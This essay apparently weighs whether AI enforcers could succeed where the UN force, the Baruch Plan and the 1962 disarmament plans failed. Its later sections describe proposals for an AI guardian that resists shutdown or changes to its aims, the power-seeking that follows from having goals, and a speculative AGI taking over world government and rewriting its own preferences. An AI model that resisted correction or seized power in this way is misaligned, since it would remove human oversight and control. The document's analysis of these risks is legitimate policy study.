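# Which causes of world government's failure would not apply to an AI enforcer

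## Plans for a world authority limited to security, and why they failed

World government is the idea of a single political authority over all humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces proposals for one back to ancient times, but nobody has built one. A full world government would legislate, tax, judge and police much as national governments do. A security-only authority would have the power only to prevent war and control certain weapons. States under it would keep their own laws, economies and constitutions, but would give up the right to wage war and some or all of the weapons for waging it. Governments have discussed several such plans since the First World War and have put none into effect.

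Those plans relied on human inspectors, soldiers and diplomats. An AI enforcer is an AI system that does some or all of the inspecting, judging and use of force for a security-only authority in place of people. Using one might avoid the problem if the plans failed because of the people who had to carry them out, but it may change little if they failed because of what states were willing to accept.

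In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe give up their right to make war to a permanent congress and jointly attack any member who defied it. Rousseau thought the scheme perfectly rational but did not expect the princes to agree to it. He wrote that only a revolution could found such a league, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages. Kant worried about what would happen if such a plan succeeded, and warned that a universal despotism would end "in the graveyard of freedom".

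After the First World War, the French delegation in Paris asked for a League of Nations with an international force and a general staff. The British and Americans refused, and the League began without troops. The idea revived after Hiroshima. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and a year later the United World Federalists, an American campaign group, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. Both used the term "world government", but the powers they asked for were mostly those of an authority limited to security.

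### The forces promised to the United Nations

The founders of the United Nations meant its Security Council, the body responsible for peace, to have troops. Under Article 43 of the Charter of June 1945, every member promised to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available when the Council called for them. But each member first had to negotiate a special agreement with the Council on the number and type of its troops, their readiness and their general location, and then ratify it at home. No member has ever signed one. According to *Article 43*, the United Nations' record of practice under the article, the only attempt to work out terms came from the Military Staff Committee. Its members were officers from the Council's five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

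The Council gave the Committee its task on 16 February 1946. A year later the Council was still waiting for recommendations and set a deadline of 30 April 1947. The Committee met the deadline with 41 draft articles. All five delegations accepted 25 of them without conditions.

The talks broke down over article 11, on what the five permanent members would contribute. Four delegations wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their land, sea and air components. The Soviet delegation wanted contributions equal in overall strength and composition, with exceptions only by special decision of the Council. Under the four-power text, the United States could have sent mostly ships and aircraft and the Soviet Union mostly infantry. Under the Soviet text, no permanent member could normally have supplied more aircraft than the weakest of the five could match, so most American air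 and naval power would have stayed out of the force. The Council debated the article through June and into July 1947 without agreeing, and never reached the other disputed articles. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July and did not resume it. The Committee kept talking, but according to a 1948 New Zealand official report, in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, there was no very satisfactory prospect of agreement.

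The Council never reached the articles on where the forces would be based and who could withdraw them. The Soviet Union wanted every contingent garrisoned in its own country and returned there within 30 to 90 days of an operation. Britain, China and the United States wanted to base theirs wherever they had a legal right of access. China and France wanted the right to reclaim their troops for self-defence or in a national emergency.

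The five readily agreed that each contingent would keep its own national commander and discipline, and that the commander could communicate directly with his government "on all matters". The Council adopted these articles on 20 June 1947. So even if the five had settled article 11, every unit in the resulting army could have asked its own capital for instructions. The negotiators never had to face the question of whether soldiers would fight for such a body against their own country.

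### International control of the atomic bomb

While the officers argued about troops, diplomats were trying to create an authority over one weapon, the atomic bomb. The General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal to put before it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Historians call their proposal the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

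The consultants first considered a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors, but rejected it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that producing atomic power and making a bomb require mostly the same steps. Little more than a promise would therefore stop a state that ran its own plants from making bombs, and its neighbours, fearing deceit, would have reason to cheat first. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work among people who resented them, and expected it to damage the inspectors'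 morale and loyalty.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own and run every dangerous plant. Inspection would be far simpler, because any state running such a plant itself would be in breach, whatever the plant's purpose. The Authority would also do research, which would keep it up to date with new methods and help it recruit.

The Authority would have had almost no means of coercion. Barnard and colleagues did not believe that it could defend a plant against the country in which it stood, and thought that a UN guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a government that seized those on its soil would reveal its intentions while other nations still had facilities of their own. States would still have been responsible for enforcement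 in the last resort.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, kept the Authority but demanded fixed and certain penalties for offences such as holding a bomb or seizing a plant. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could block punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He was worried about delay. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, he reckoned, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

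He also left mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about later technologies. The United States would give up little at that stage, and it could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this option a "hidden U.S. veto".

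Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with nearly the opposite proposal. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted a ban on making or using atomic weapons, the destruction of existing stocks within three months, and national laws against violations within six. He would have kept the veto. Gromyko later denied that he wanted violations punished only under national law. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a committee of the Commission in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that no inspection could guarantee peace. With the veto in place, the Council could not have punished the United States or the Soviet Union, the two countries that mattered most.

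| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Mining and refining | The Authority | Private industry, under licence or inspection | States |
| End of American bombs | At a stage left to later decision | Once the control system works | Within three months |
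| Response to a violation | Early warning, then action by other states | Fixed penalties without a veto | National law, and Council action subject to the veto |

The Commission backed the American position in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a news account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, its first report called for swift punishment of wilful violators and would deny them a veto. Without Soviet consent, the plan failed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, reports that the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August.

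### Whether the Baruch Plan was ever negotiable

Some of Baruch's contemporaries thought he had made Soviet agreement harder to win. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and no voting rule would make that decision easier or harder. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, agreed, and also objected to the order of the steps. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States had decided whether to continue with the plan. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start.

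Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better process would have helped. They judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the American lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviets were twenty years from having a bomb.

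Behind these attitudes, Zaidi and Dafoe find a trade-off that no treaty wording could remove. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have produced a deal, such as military parity between the two countries, Soviet acceptance of a junior place in the world, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a possibility the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated about.

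The Soviet papers published so far fit this reading. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the University of Maryland's collection of these papers, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore have the stronger argument for the summer of 1946, but their case is weaker for earlier dates. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. They did not, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered an offer made before Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the literature on Soviet policy is thin, and that the episode is in a sense one observation.

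*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that writers on AI policy have mostly taken the plan's failure as a warning. The failure is better evidence for a general warning than for any particular explanation of it. If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, we can learn little from its failure about how much any one of them contributed.

### General and complete disarmament, 1961 and 1962

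The most sweeping attempt came fifteen years later, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. On 20 September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin issued a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for order at home, and would supply men for a UN peace force. An international disarmament organisation would send inspectors wherever they needed to go, and no state could veto their access. Five days later President Kennedy presented an American programme, *Freedom from War*, to the General Assembly. At an eighteen-nation conference in Geneva, the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on 15 March 1962, and the United States submitted an outline of one on 18 April.

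Both drafts would have abolished national armies in three stages, but they differed on timing and order. The Soviet draft allowed four years in total. Its first stage eliminated all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, along with every foreign base. The American draft cut major weapons by 30 per cent in the first three years and by half of the remainder in the next three, and left the length of the last stage open. Each plan suited the country that proposed it. The Soviet plan would quickly have removed the nuclear forces and bases with which the United States offset Soviet armies in Europe. The American plan would have preserved the existing balance, then in America's favour, through years of inspection. In September 1962 Gromyko, by now foreign minister, offered to let both sides keep a limited number of missiles for longer, which reduced the disagreement but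 did not end it.

Inspection divided the two governments more deeply. The Americans wanted to count the weapons a state kept as well as watch it destroy the ones it gave up, since a government could scrap a hundred missiles in public and hide a hundred more. McCloy had tried to include this in the joint statement, but Zorin refused, and the two men recorded their disagreement in letters on the day they announced the statement. The Soviet government regarded inspection of the remaining weapons as espionage until disarmament was complete. The Americans then suggested that each country divide its territory into zones, with inspectors searching more zones as the country gave up more weapons, but the Soviets did not accept.

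The governments also had to settle who would command the peace force. In the American draft, the force would grow until no state could challenge it. In the Soviet draft, states would supply police units through agreements under Article 43, which had produced nothing since 1945. Western, socialist and neutral countries would share the command equally, and the Security Council, with its vetoes, would decide when to use the force. The economist Thomas Schelling was then studying what any such force could do against a great power. The conference did not collapse at any single moment, but by 1963 the governments had turned to smaller measures, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

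### The five obstacles

Explanations of these failures usually come down to five obstacles, though the three attempts do not show them equally well.

Sovereignty is a state's claim to have no authority above it, especially in decisions about its own defence. It is the strongest obstacle when a state must give up something it could not easily recover. The atomic plans of 1946 are the best example, because the Authority would have owned mines and plants on national soil. That June, The Spectator (1946) remarked that real control implied an authority "to which every State must surrender sovereign rights".

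An authority with a human army depends on the cooperation of its troops, who must obey it, possibly against their own country, and of their governments, which must not call them home. Article 43 of the UN Charter is the clearest case. The forces provided under it were to have national commanders, and France and China asked for a right to recall their troops.

The fear of tyranny is that a body strong enough to stop any war would also be strong enough to rule, and that nobody could then remove it. Negotiators usually had a narrower fear, that a rival would capture the authority. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation in 1946, expected any international control body to be "in reality, probably… American". The clearest example of this fear is the dispute over the peace force of 1962. The United States proposed a force that no state could resist, and the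 Soviet Union wanted a share of the command and a veto over its use.

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. It has a gap wherever inspectors could miss a violation, and closing that gap may require exposing secrets that a state has good reason to guard. Barnard and colleagues gave the fullest account of this problem in 1946, but the 1961 dispute over hidden and retained weapons is the clearest example.

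Great powers can have two kinds of veto, which people often confuse. A legal veto is a formal right to block a decision, such as the one held by permanent members of the Security Council. A veto by force is a state's ability to defeat a decision by resisting or retaliating, regardless of the voting rules. In the dispute over the Baruch Plan, Baruch attacked the legal veto, and his critics replied that the veto by force would remain even if the legal veto were abolished.

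The five causes overlap. The quarrels over stages, for example, involved several of them. In 1946 and again in 1962, each side feared that it would disarm or open its territory first and that the other would then stop. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because nobody can make every side keep to it later. Better verification or a trustworthy force would ease the problem, but neither would settle who goes first.

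Because the obstacles overlapped, it is risky to assume that removing one would have made a plan succeed. Perfectly obedient troops would not have settled the 1947 argument over article 11, which was about whose aircraft would take part and how many. Perfect inspection in 1946 might have made Stalin more hostile, because it would have shown an enemy where to aim. But some plan may also have failed only because several obstacles combined, in which case removing any one of them would have been enough. Three failures during one rivalry between two powers are not enough evidence to distinguish these possibilities.

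The record is also limited because all three attempts failed before any authority existed. They are evidence about founding, the stage at which states decide whether to create the authority. They offer only the planners' expectations about operation, the stage at which the authority has to act. They can't show whether Article 43 contingents would have obeyed orders or whether the Atomic Development Authority would have kept control of its plants.

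### Three forms of AI enforcer

How an AI enforcer would affect these obstacles depends on how much of the enforcement it takes over. In its most modest form, it would be an unarmed inspector that studies satellite images, sensor readings and records for signs of forbidden activity and reports what it finds. People would judge the findings, and states would keep control of armed force. This is close to the inspectorate that the consultants of 1946 thought inadequate, except that machines would do the tedious work.

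A machine force under a human council would add weapons, with autonomous systems replacing national contingents and the council's representatives deciding when to use them. It would resemble the peace force of the 1962 drafts, but without soldiers. The council would still need voting rules, including a rule about vetoes.

An AI guardian, the strongest form of AI enforcer, would act on a fixed mandate without human orders for each action. The mandate is the set of written rules on what the enforcer must prevent, what it may do and who may change the rules. No council could block the guardian's response to a violation, even if that response was a mistake. Much would therefore depend on alignment, which means that an AI system reliably pursues the goals or rules it was meant to have. A guardian able to overcome a nuclear-armed state would probably have to be a superintelligence, an AI that far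 exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Each form of AI enforcer could remove an obstacle to a world authority, leave it in place or make it worse. Its effects on founding the authority and on operating it have to be judged separately, because they can be opposite. Troops that never refuse an order would make an existing authority more dependable, but a government deciding whether to join might decline because it could never persuade those troops or call them home.

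## The case that an AI guardian would remove the human weak points

Much of the distrust in the earlier negotiations concerned the people who would have served a world authority, since they might have been loyal first to their own governments. Supporters of an AI guardian argue that a machine could do their work without a nationality or a career to protect. If so, governments might trust it with powers they have never been willing to give one another's officers and officials.

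### From Parkhill to the night watchman

In 1966 D. F. Parkhill, writing about the "computer utility", noted that the United States was joining the command systems of its army, navy and air force to the information systems of agencies such as the CIA. He thought the Soviet Union might be doing the same. In a more rational world, he suggested, engineers could connect the two countries' systems into a "global peace-control system under the United Nations", which would help human commanders police an arms-control agreement and direct peacekeeping forces.

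In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed putting an AI in charge, an idea he returned to in 2012. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would make it much more than a security-only authority. Goertzel accepted that installing it would require either one party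 acting without permission or closer cooperation between powerful governments than existed at the time.

Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, credits Goertzel with the idea but thinks a superintelligent nanny would be too hard to control. He would instead use narrow AI, which outperforms people only at particular tasks such as breaking codes, planning strategy or searching surveillance data. These systems would form a global AI police that finds and stops anyone building a dangerous AI. To install it, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first have to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition combined. Turchin calls the plan "dangerous but realistic". It avoids having to control a superintelligence by leaving the machines under one government's control, but other governments would have no more reason to trust them than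 to trust that government's army.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives a much fuller design for a guardian that serves no single state (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation, and later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about nearly the same idea in 2022, under nearly the same name. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a term in political theory that Robert Nozick popularised for a state that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else.

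In the author's scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and expect to have it within a year or two. War between them is possible, and developers have more or less learned to make AI systems they can trust. The two governments then agree to end the race by building one system together and giving it the job of keeping the peace.

### How the night watchman would work

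The founding powers would first negotiate a written list of the watchman's duties. They would then open the training process to one another, so that each could check that the developers had used the agreed text and that nobody had hidden a backdoor in the system. The author thinks it is realistic to hope for a process that the powers mostly trust. Some of the compromises might be unattractive, such as an exception for Taiwan to secure China's agreement. The author cites the US Constitution as a precedent. Its drafters compromised on the slave trade and the representation of states because a wide range of bargains seemed better than no union.

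The watchman's main duties would be to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or a large biological attack. National governments would still deal with ordinary crime. Under the proposal, the watchman would also stop extortion in negotiations, early claims to large parts of space, and attempts to entrench a regime permanently with AI. These additions go well beyond a security-only mandate, and the case for a guardian does not depend on them. One reader called them unnecessary and likely to make the proposal fail, because most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense and few governments would give them up.

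In the author's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland, and the watchman tells the Russian government that it has seen the preparations and that the invasion will fail. A rational government would then back down. If Russia did not, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. No council would meet between the warning and the response, so nobody could cause the delay that Baruch feared in 1946. But the author does not explain how the watchman would disarm a nuclear power before it could retaliate. The founding states might supply forces and resources at the start, and the author expects the most capable AI in the world to keep the peace fairly easily after that.

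The watchman would need to see enough of the world to do this. Preparations for an invasion are hard to hide. A small laboratory making a virus is easier to hide, but the author guesses that even this problem is manageable. One reader added that an AI inspector has an advantage over a human one because its operators can wipe its memory of everything except its official report. Another replied that people would rightly distrust a promise to search only for biological weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes later.

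Other superintelligences would be the greatest threat to the watchman's position. The watchman would either block the training of such systems or audit them to check that they would not do anything it had a duty to prevent. It would keep improving itself and raise the limit on what others could safely build, to avoid holding AI at one level for ever. It might pay for this by earning money in the world economy. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the founders had agreed in advance.

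The founders could settle foreseeable disputes over the mandate in its text. For later ones, the author suggests a court-like panel, perhaps made up of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistants. Alternatively, the founders could instruct the watchman to predict what a particular panel would decide, or what bargain between the world's powers would be fair, given how much power each has. With a real panel, governments would fight over the appointments, much as they fought over command of the 1962 peace force. A simulated panel would avoid that fight, but a government that lost a ruling could not easily check whether the simulation was accurate.

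Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would require a consensus of the major powers. The rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China might no longer be among them in a hundred years. The legal veto would survive in this design, since a consensus rule lets each major power block amendments, but it would no longer apply to the use of force. If countries later chose to form a world government without coercion, the watchman would not stop them.

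The author also offers variants in case the powers cannot agree on a single system. A Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Nobody has settled what would happen if the American watchman moved to stop an attack on Taiwan and the Chinese watchman moved to stop the American one. The founders could instead divide the work by function, with separate systems for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Or one system could decide on an action, a second could check that the mandate allowed it, and a third could carry it out. Dividing the work by function or by step reduces the damage that one faulty system could do, whereas using two national watchmen ties each system to a country again.

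### The argument by premises

The argument behind these designs is that past authorities failed because their agents had national loyalties, private ambitions and short terms of office, and that an AI could be built without these. On this view, states withheld power from a world authority because they distrusted such agents, so they could give an AI guardian the power they denied to people.

The first premise is partly true. It fits the disputes over who would command international troops and who could recall them. It also fits a problem raised in a recent paper. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy them. A sincere promise from today's government may not be enough, because its officials will leave office and power may change those who stay. The paper calls this the "type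 shift" problem. But the premise does not fit Stalin's determination to have a bomb or the 1947 quarrel over national contributions, which were conflicts between governments.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) offers the best support for the second premise. It asks whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task as well as a person, could sustain an institution for millions of years. The paper points out that institutions can currently delegate work only to people, who also care about survival, status and sex. Developers could design an AI to pursue its assigned goal more single-mindedly, test it in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read its thoughts. It would not age, and copies in many places would let it survive accidents and assassination. Before an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy that had not had a chance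 to drift from the original values. A regime whose soldiers and officials were all aligned AIs would not have to fear a coup, since a coup usually needs the help or inaction of the regime's own forces.

Private ambition is harder to rule out. Goertzel answers the worry about a power-hungry nanny by saying that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to turn selfish. He dismisses the argument that nearly any AI would seek resources and power, because he thinks it applies mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength. But an AI whose only goal is to carry out its mandate still has a reason to gather power and avoid being switched off, because it cannot carry out the mandate otherwise. Turner and colleagues, cited in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), have proved that under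 certain conditions the best strategy for most goals involves acquiring and keeping power. The founders would want some of this behaviour, since the night watchman has a duty to protect itself, but they would have to make sure that it stopped at the limits they had set.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from its premises to its conclusion. A government may refuse to live under an AI even if the AI reliably does what its mandate requires. Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions from political theory and AI safety research: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting it or shutting it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. The authority has structural failures on four of them. Better institutional design might repair the failures of scope and resilience. The other two would remain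 even if the authority were perfectly benevolent, because people could not follow the reasons for its decisions or effectively contest them. Rost also finds that the checks on the authority would weaken together, since all of them rely on people's ability to oversee it.

Central banks and constitutional courts do not fully meet these demanding standards either, and governments have joined plenty of arrangements that a political philosopher would call illegitimate. Rost's analysis is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that states should trust a guardian than to the prediction that they would. A narrow mandate also helps the guardian, because anyone can see whether a war has broken out, and governments might come to trust a good record without understanding how the guardian achieved it. The record would be much harder to judge if the guardian had disarmed a country that denied planning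 an attack. Other governments would see only that no attack had happened, and they would see the same thing if the guardian had been wrong about the plan.

### AI systems as a solution to commitment problems

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the ability to give AI systems arbitrary goals "could provide a solution to commitment problems", a claim that does not depend on the faults of human agents. Several governments that disagree deeply but would accept a compromise could together design an AI system that embodies the compromise, and give it enough military power to enforce it. None of them would then have to rely on the others' future goodwill. A jointly built enforcer could, for example, have held both superpowers to a disarmament timetable in 1962.

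A simple model by Patell and Guest shows what such a system would have to overcome. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival must choose whether to attack before that happens. The first state promises restraint and arranges to suffer a penalty, m, if it breaks its word. An aggressive state values dominating the rival at V. Once it has the advantage, it gains V − m by breaking the promise and nothing by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if V is no greater than m. Offering the promise doesn't prove good intentions either, because an aggressive state would make the same offer, wait until it was strong enough, and then strike.

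With stakes this high, ordinary penalties are too small. Losing its reputation matters little to a state that no longer needs partners. Patell and Guest consider having the United States place money or AI chips in escrow with a third party, which could seize them after a violation. But a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a state with overwhelming power might take its property back.

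A guardian would instead be strong enough to stop a state that broke its promise, so the state would never collect V and the size of the penalty would hardly matter. Patell and Guest call a measure that removes an option altogether a "foreclosure guarantee". They consider ways for the United States to build such guarantees into its own AI systems, and find serious difficulties. Rivals would have to verify how the known systems behave and that no secret ones exist, and a restrained AI might help build an unrestrained successor. A joint guardian could deal with successors by controlling the training of new AI, but the founders would still have to verify the guardian itself.

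The guardian also can't enforce the agreement to build it. Until it is running, the leading country could pull out and try to win outright, and its rivals could attack because they fear it will. One reader of the night-watchman proposal, who had devised a similar "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers, expected a tense standoff in which every founder would be tempted to evade the council and would need constant watching. Uncertainty may make this period less dangerous than the model implies. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. In that case, they argue, moderate reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

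States could also use AI to keep their commitments without creating a guardian. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a designated treaty. If these agents did much of a state's military and intelligence work, the state would find it harder to cheat. Governments would give up far less to set up this system than to set up a guardian, since each would keep its own forces. But the system would offer less protection, because a government could secretly run other agents without the restriction.

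Commitment devices can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how AI agents that reliably carry out conditional promises could also carry out conditional threats, which would help with extortion and brinkmanship and make it impossible to back down in a crisis. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent. The guardian is the second kind, so the parties have some protection at the start, when each can refuse terms that amount to a threat against it.

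### Whether judges and commitments were ever scarce

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that world government had failed for lack of impartiality or commitment. Governments could always have found human judges with little stake in a dispute, yet powerful states rarely deferred to them. The reader was also unsure that even a perfectly aligned AI could be more impartial than the best human judges.

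A supporter of the guardian can answer that a powerful state can ignore a court because the court has no army, whereas the guardian could enforce its own rulings. But the supporter then concedes that the earlier judges failed for lack of force rather than lack of fairness. A government that avoided human courts to stay free to ignore them has even more reason to avoid a judge it can't ignore. Impartial AI would help most where a government wanted a neutral body but suspected every candidate of working for a rival, as the Soviet adviser Skobeltsyn did in 1946.

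The same reader thought that strong commitments were already possible. Governments could agree that if one of them broke a certain rule, the others would attack it with nuclear weapons. In the reader's view, they have not done so because they do not know what they want to commit to. Some ingenious commitments have been made without AI. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, once a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish now worked in favour of punishment. To solve the problem of who goes first, some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined.

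This objection is partly right. A threat to start a nuclear war over a broken rule is hard to believe, because leaders would have strong reasons not to carry it out. Penalties that work between rough equals also stop working when one state is about to outgrow the rest, as Patell and Guest's model shows. A guardian could help in both cases, but it could not supply the terms of the agreement, and it would have nothing to enforce without them.

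Another reader raised a problem with those terms. War is now the last resort in every negotiation between states, so if the guardian abolishes it, something else must decide what happens when talks fail. On Earth, that might be existing property rights. In space, where nobody owns anything yet, there is no obvious default. A major power that expected to do worse under the new rule than without a guardian would have reason to oppose the guardian from the start.

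### What the argument assumes about alignment

The night-watchman proposal depends on developers first solving the alignment problem, or at least solving it well enough to trust the result. The guardian must follow its mandate in situations that nobody tested and keep following it as it becomes more intelligent, and rival governments must be able to confirm this before they hand over power. Patell and Guest describe even the narrower task of making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues offered no solution to alignment, but suspected that enough time and effort would produce one.

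The designs also differ in how much their builders have to solve. Goertzel barred his nanny from quickly improving itself because he thought it would be hard, both philosophically and technically, to keep an AI's goals fixed while it radically changed its own design. The night watchman must improve itself to stay ahead of its rivals, so its builders would need to solve the problem Goertzel wanted to avoid. Some of the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues suggest would help. For example, if many copies of a system vote on a decision, their random errors tend to cancel out, but the vote wouldn't correct a flaw that all the copies acquired in training.

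Some readers of the proposal thought the assumption was too generous. One pointed to emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. This reader inferred that a guardian would probably have values beyond its mandate and that governments could not count on it to be politically neutral. If that is right, removing national loyalty from an AI takes more than leaving it out of the instructions. Another reader asked why anyone who could align a superintelligence so well would use it only as a watchman, rather than to promote human flourishing in general. The guardian's supporters have a good answer, which is that governments that disagree about how people should live may still agree that they do not want to be invaded.

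Ira Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, thinks governments may not get to make the decision. He expects artificial general intelligence to improve itself so fast that it could set up a world government, and thinks it probably would, to stabilise the world and secure its own position. The first such system would be able to stop competitors from emerging. No state would have to agree, so the obstacles to founding an authority would disappear. But Straus also expects the system to rewrite whatever preferences its programmers gave it, and advises people to think about how to persuade it. The outcome might be a totalitarian nightmare, a libertarian paradise, or both. His argument that such a system is inevitable if possible does not show that it would choose to govern. If it did, it would be free of national loyalty, but no mandate would bind it, and states would have lost the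 grounds on which they were supposed to trust it.

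## The case that sovereignty would survive a change of enforcer

In the 1940s Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, argued that a police force works only inside a community that already exists. If he was right, replacing human police with impartial machines would not remove the main obstacle to a world authority, which is how nations regard one another.

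### Why Niebuhr and Hoffmann expected an international police to fail

Niebuhr first made the argument against wartime planners in a 1942 essay (republished in Providence, 2017). He complained that some of them treated national sovereignty as a mistake in legal theory that better laws could correct. Others, he wrote, wanted a central pool of power for an international police "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool".

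Niebuhr developed the argument in his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a little to unite the people under it. In a working state, most people obey because they accept the government as theirs, and the police deal with the few who do not. If whole sections of the population reject the government, more police will not make them loyal. Niebuhr compared the community to a body and police power to its arm, which cannot put the body together if the body is in pieces.

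Niebuhr made a similar point about founding in a 1946 essay. Lovin explains in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that Niebuhr rejected the idea of a worldwide social contract because communities had always held together long before their members consciously set out to change them. Niebuhr also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

Many supporters of world government hoped that fear of atomic war would hold the nations together. Niebuhr had already written, in *Factors of Cohesion* (The Spectator, 1943), that fear of a common enemy helped unite the wartime allies and that victory would remove that fear. In 1949 he added that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but never because they feared each other.

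According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niebuhr worried that a world government without a community would have to rule by authoritarian means. He did not think that force was useless without a community. An AI guardian could rule this way more easily than any human government, since it would need no willing soldiers and much less willing obedience. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that nations would agree to a guardian than that a guardian could keep the peace.

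The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann came to a similar view by studying how states behave. *Erewhon or Lilliput?*, his contribution to the symposium *International Force* (1963), asks what kinds of international force are compatible with the existing system of states. Hoffmann did not believe that ambitious formal agreements could succeed until that system had begun to change radically. The disarmament planners of 1962 had hoped that an agreement would bring about the change.

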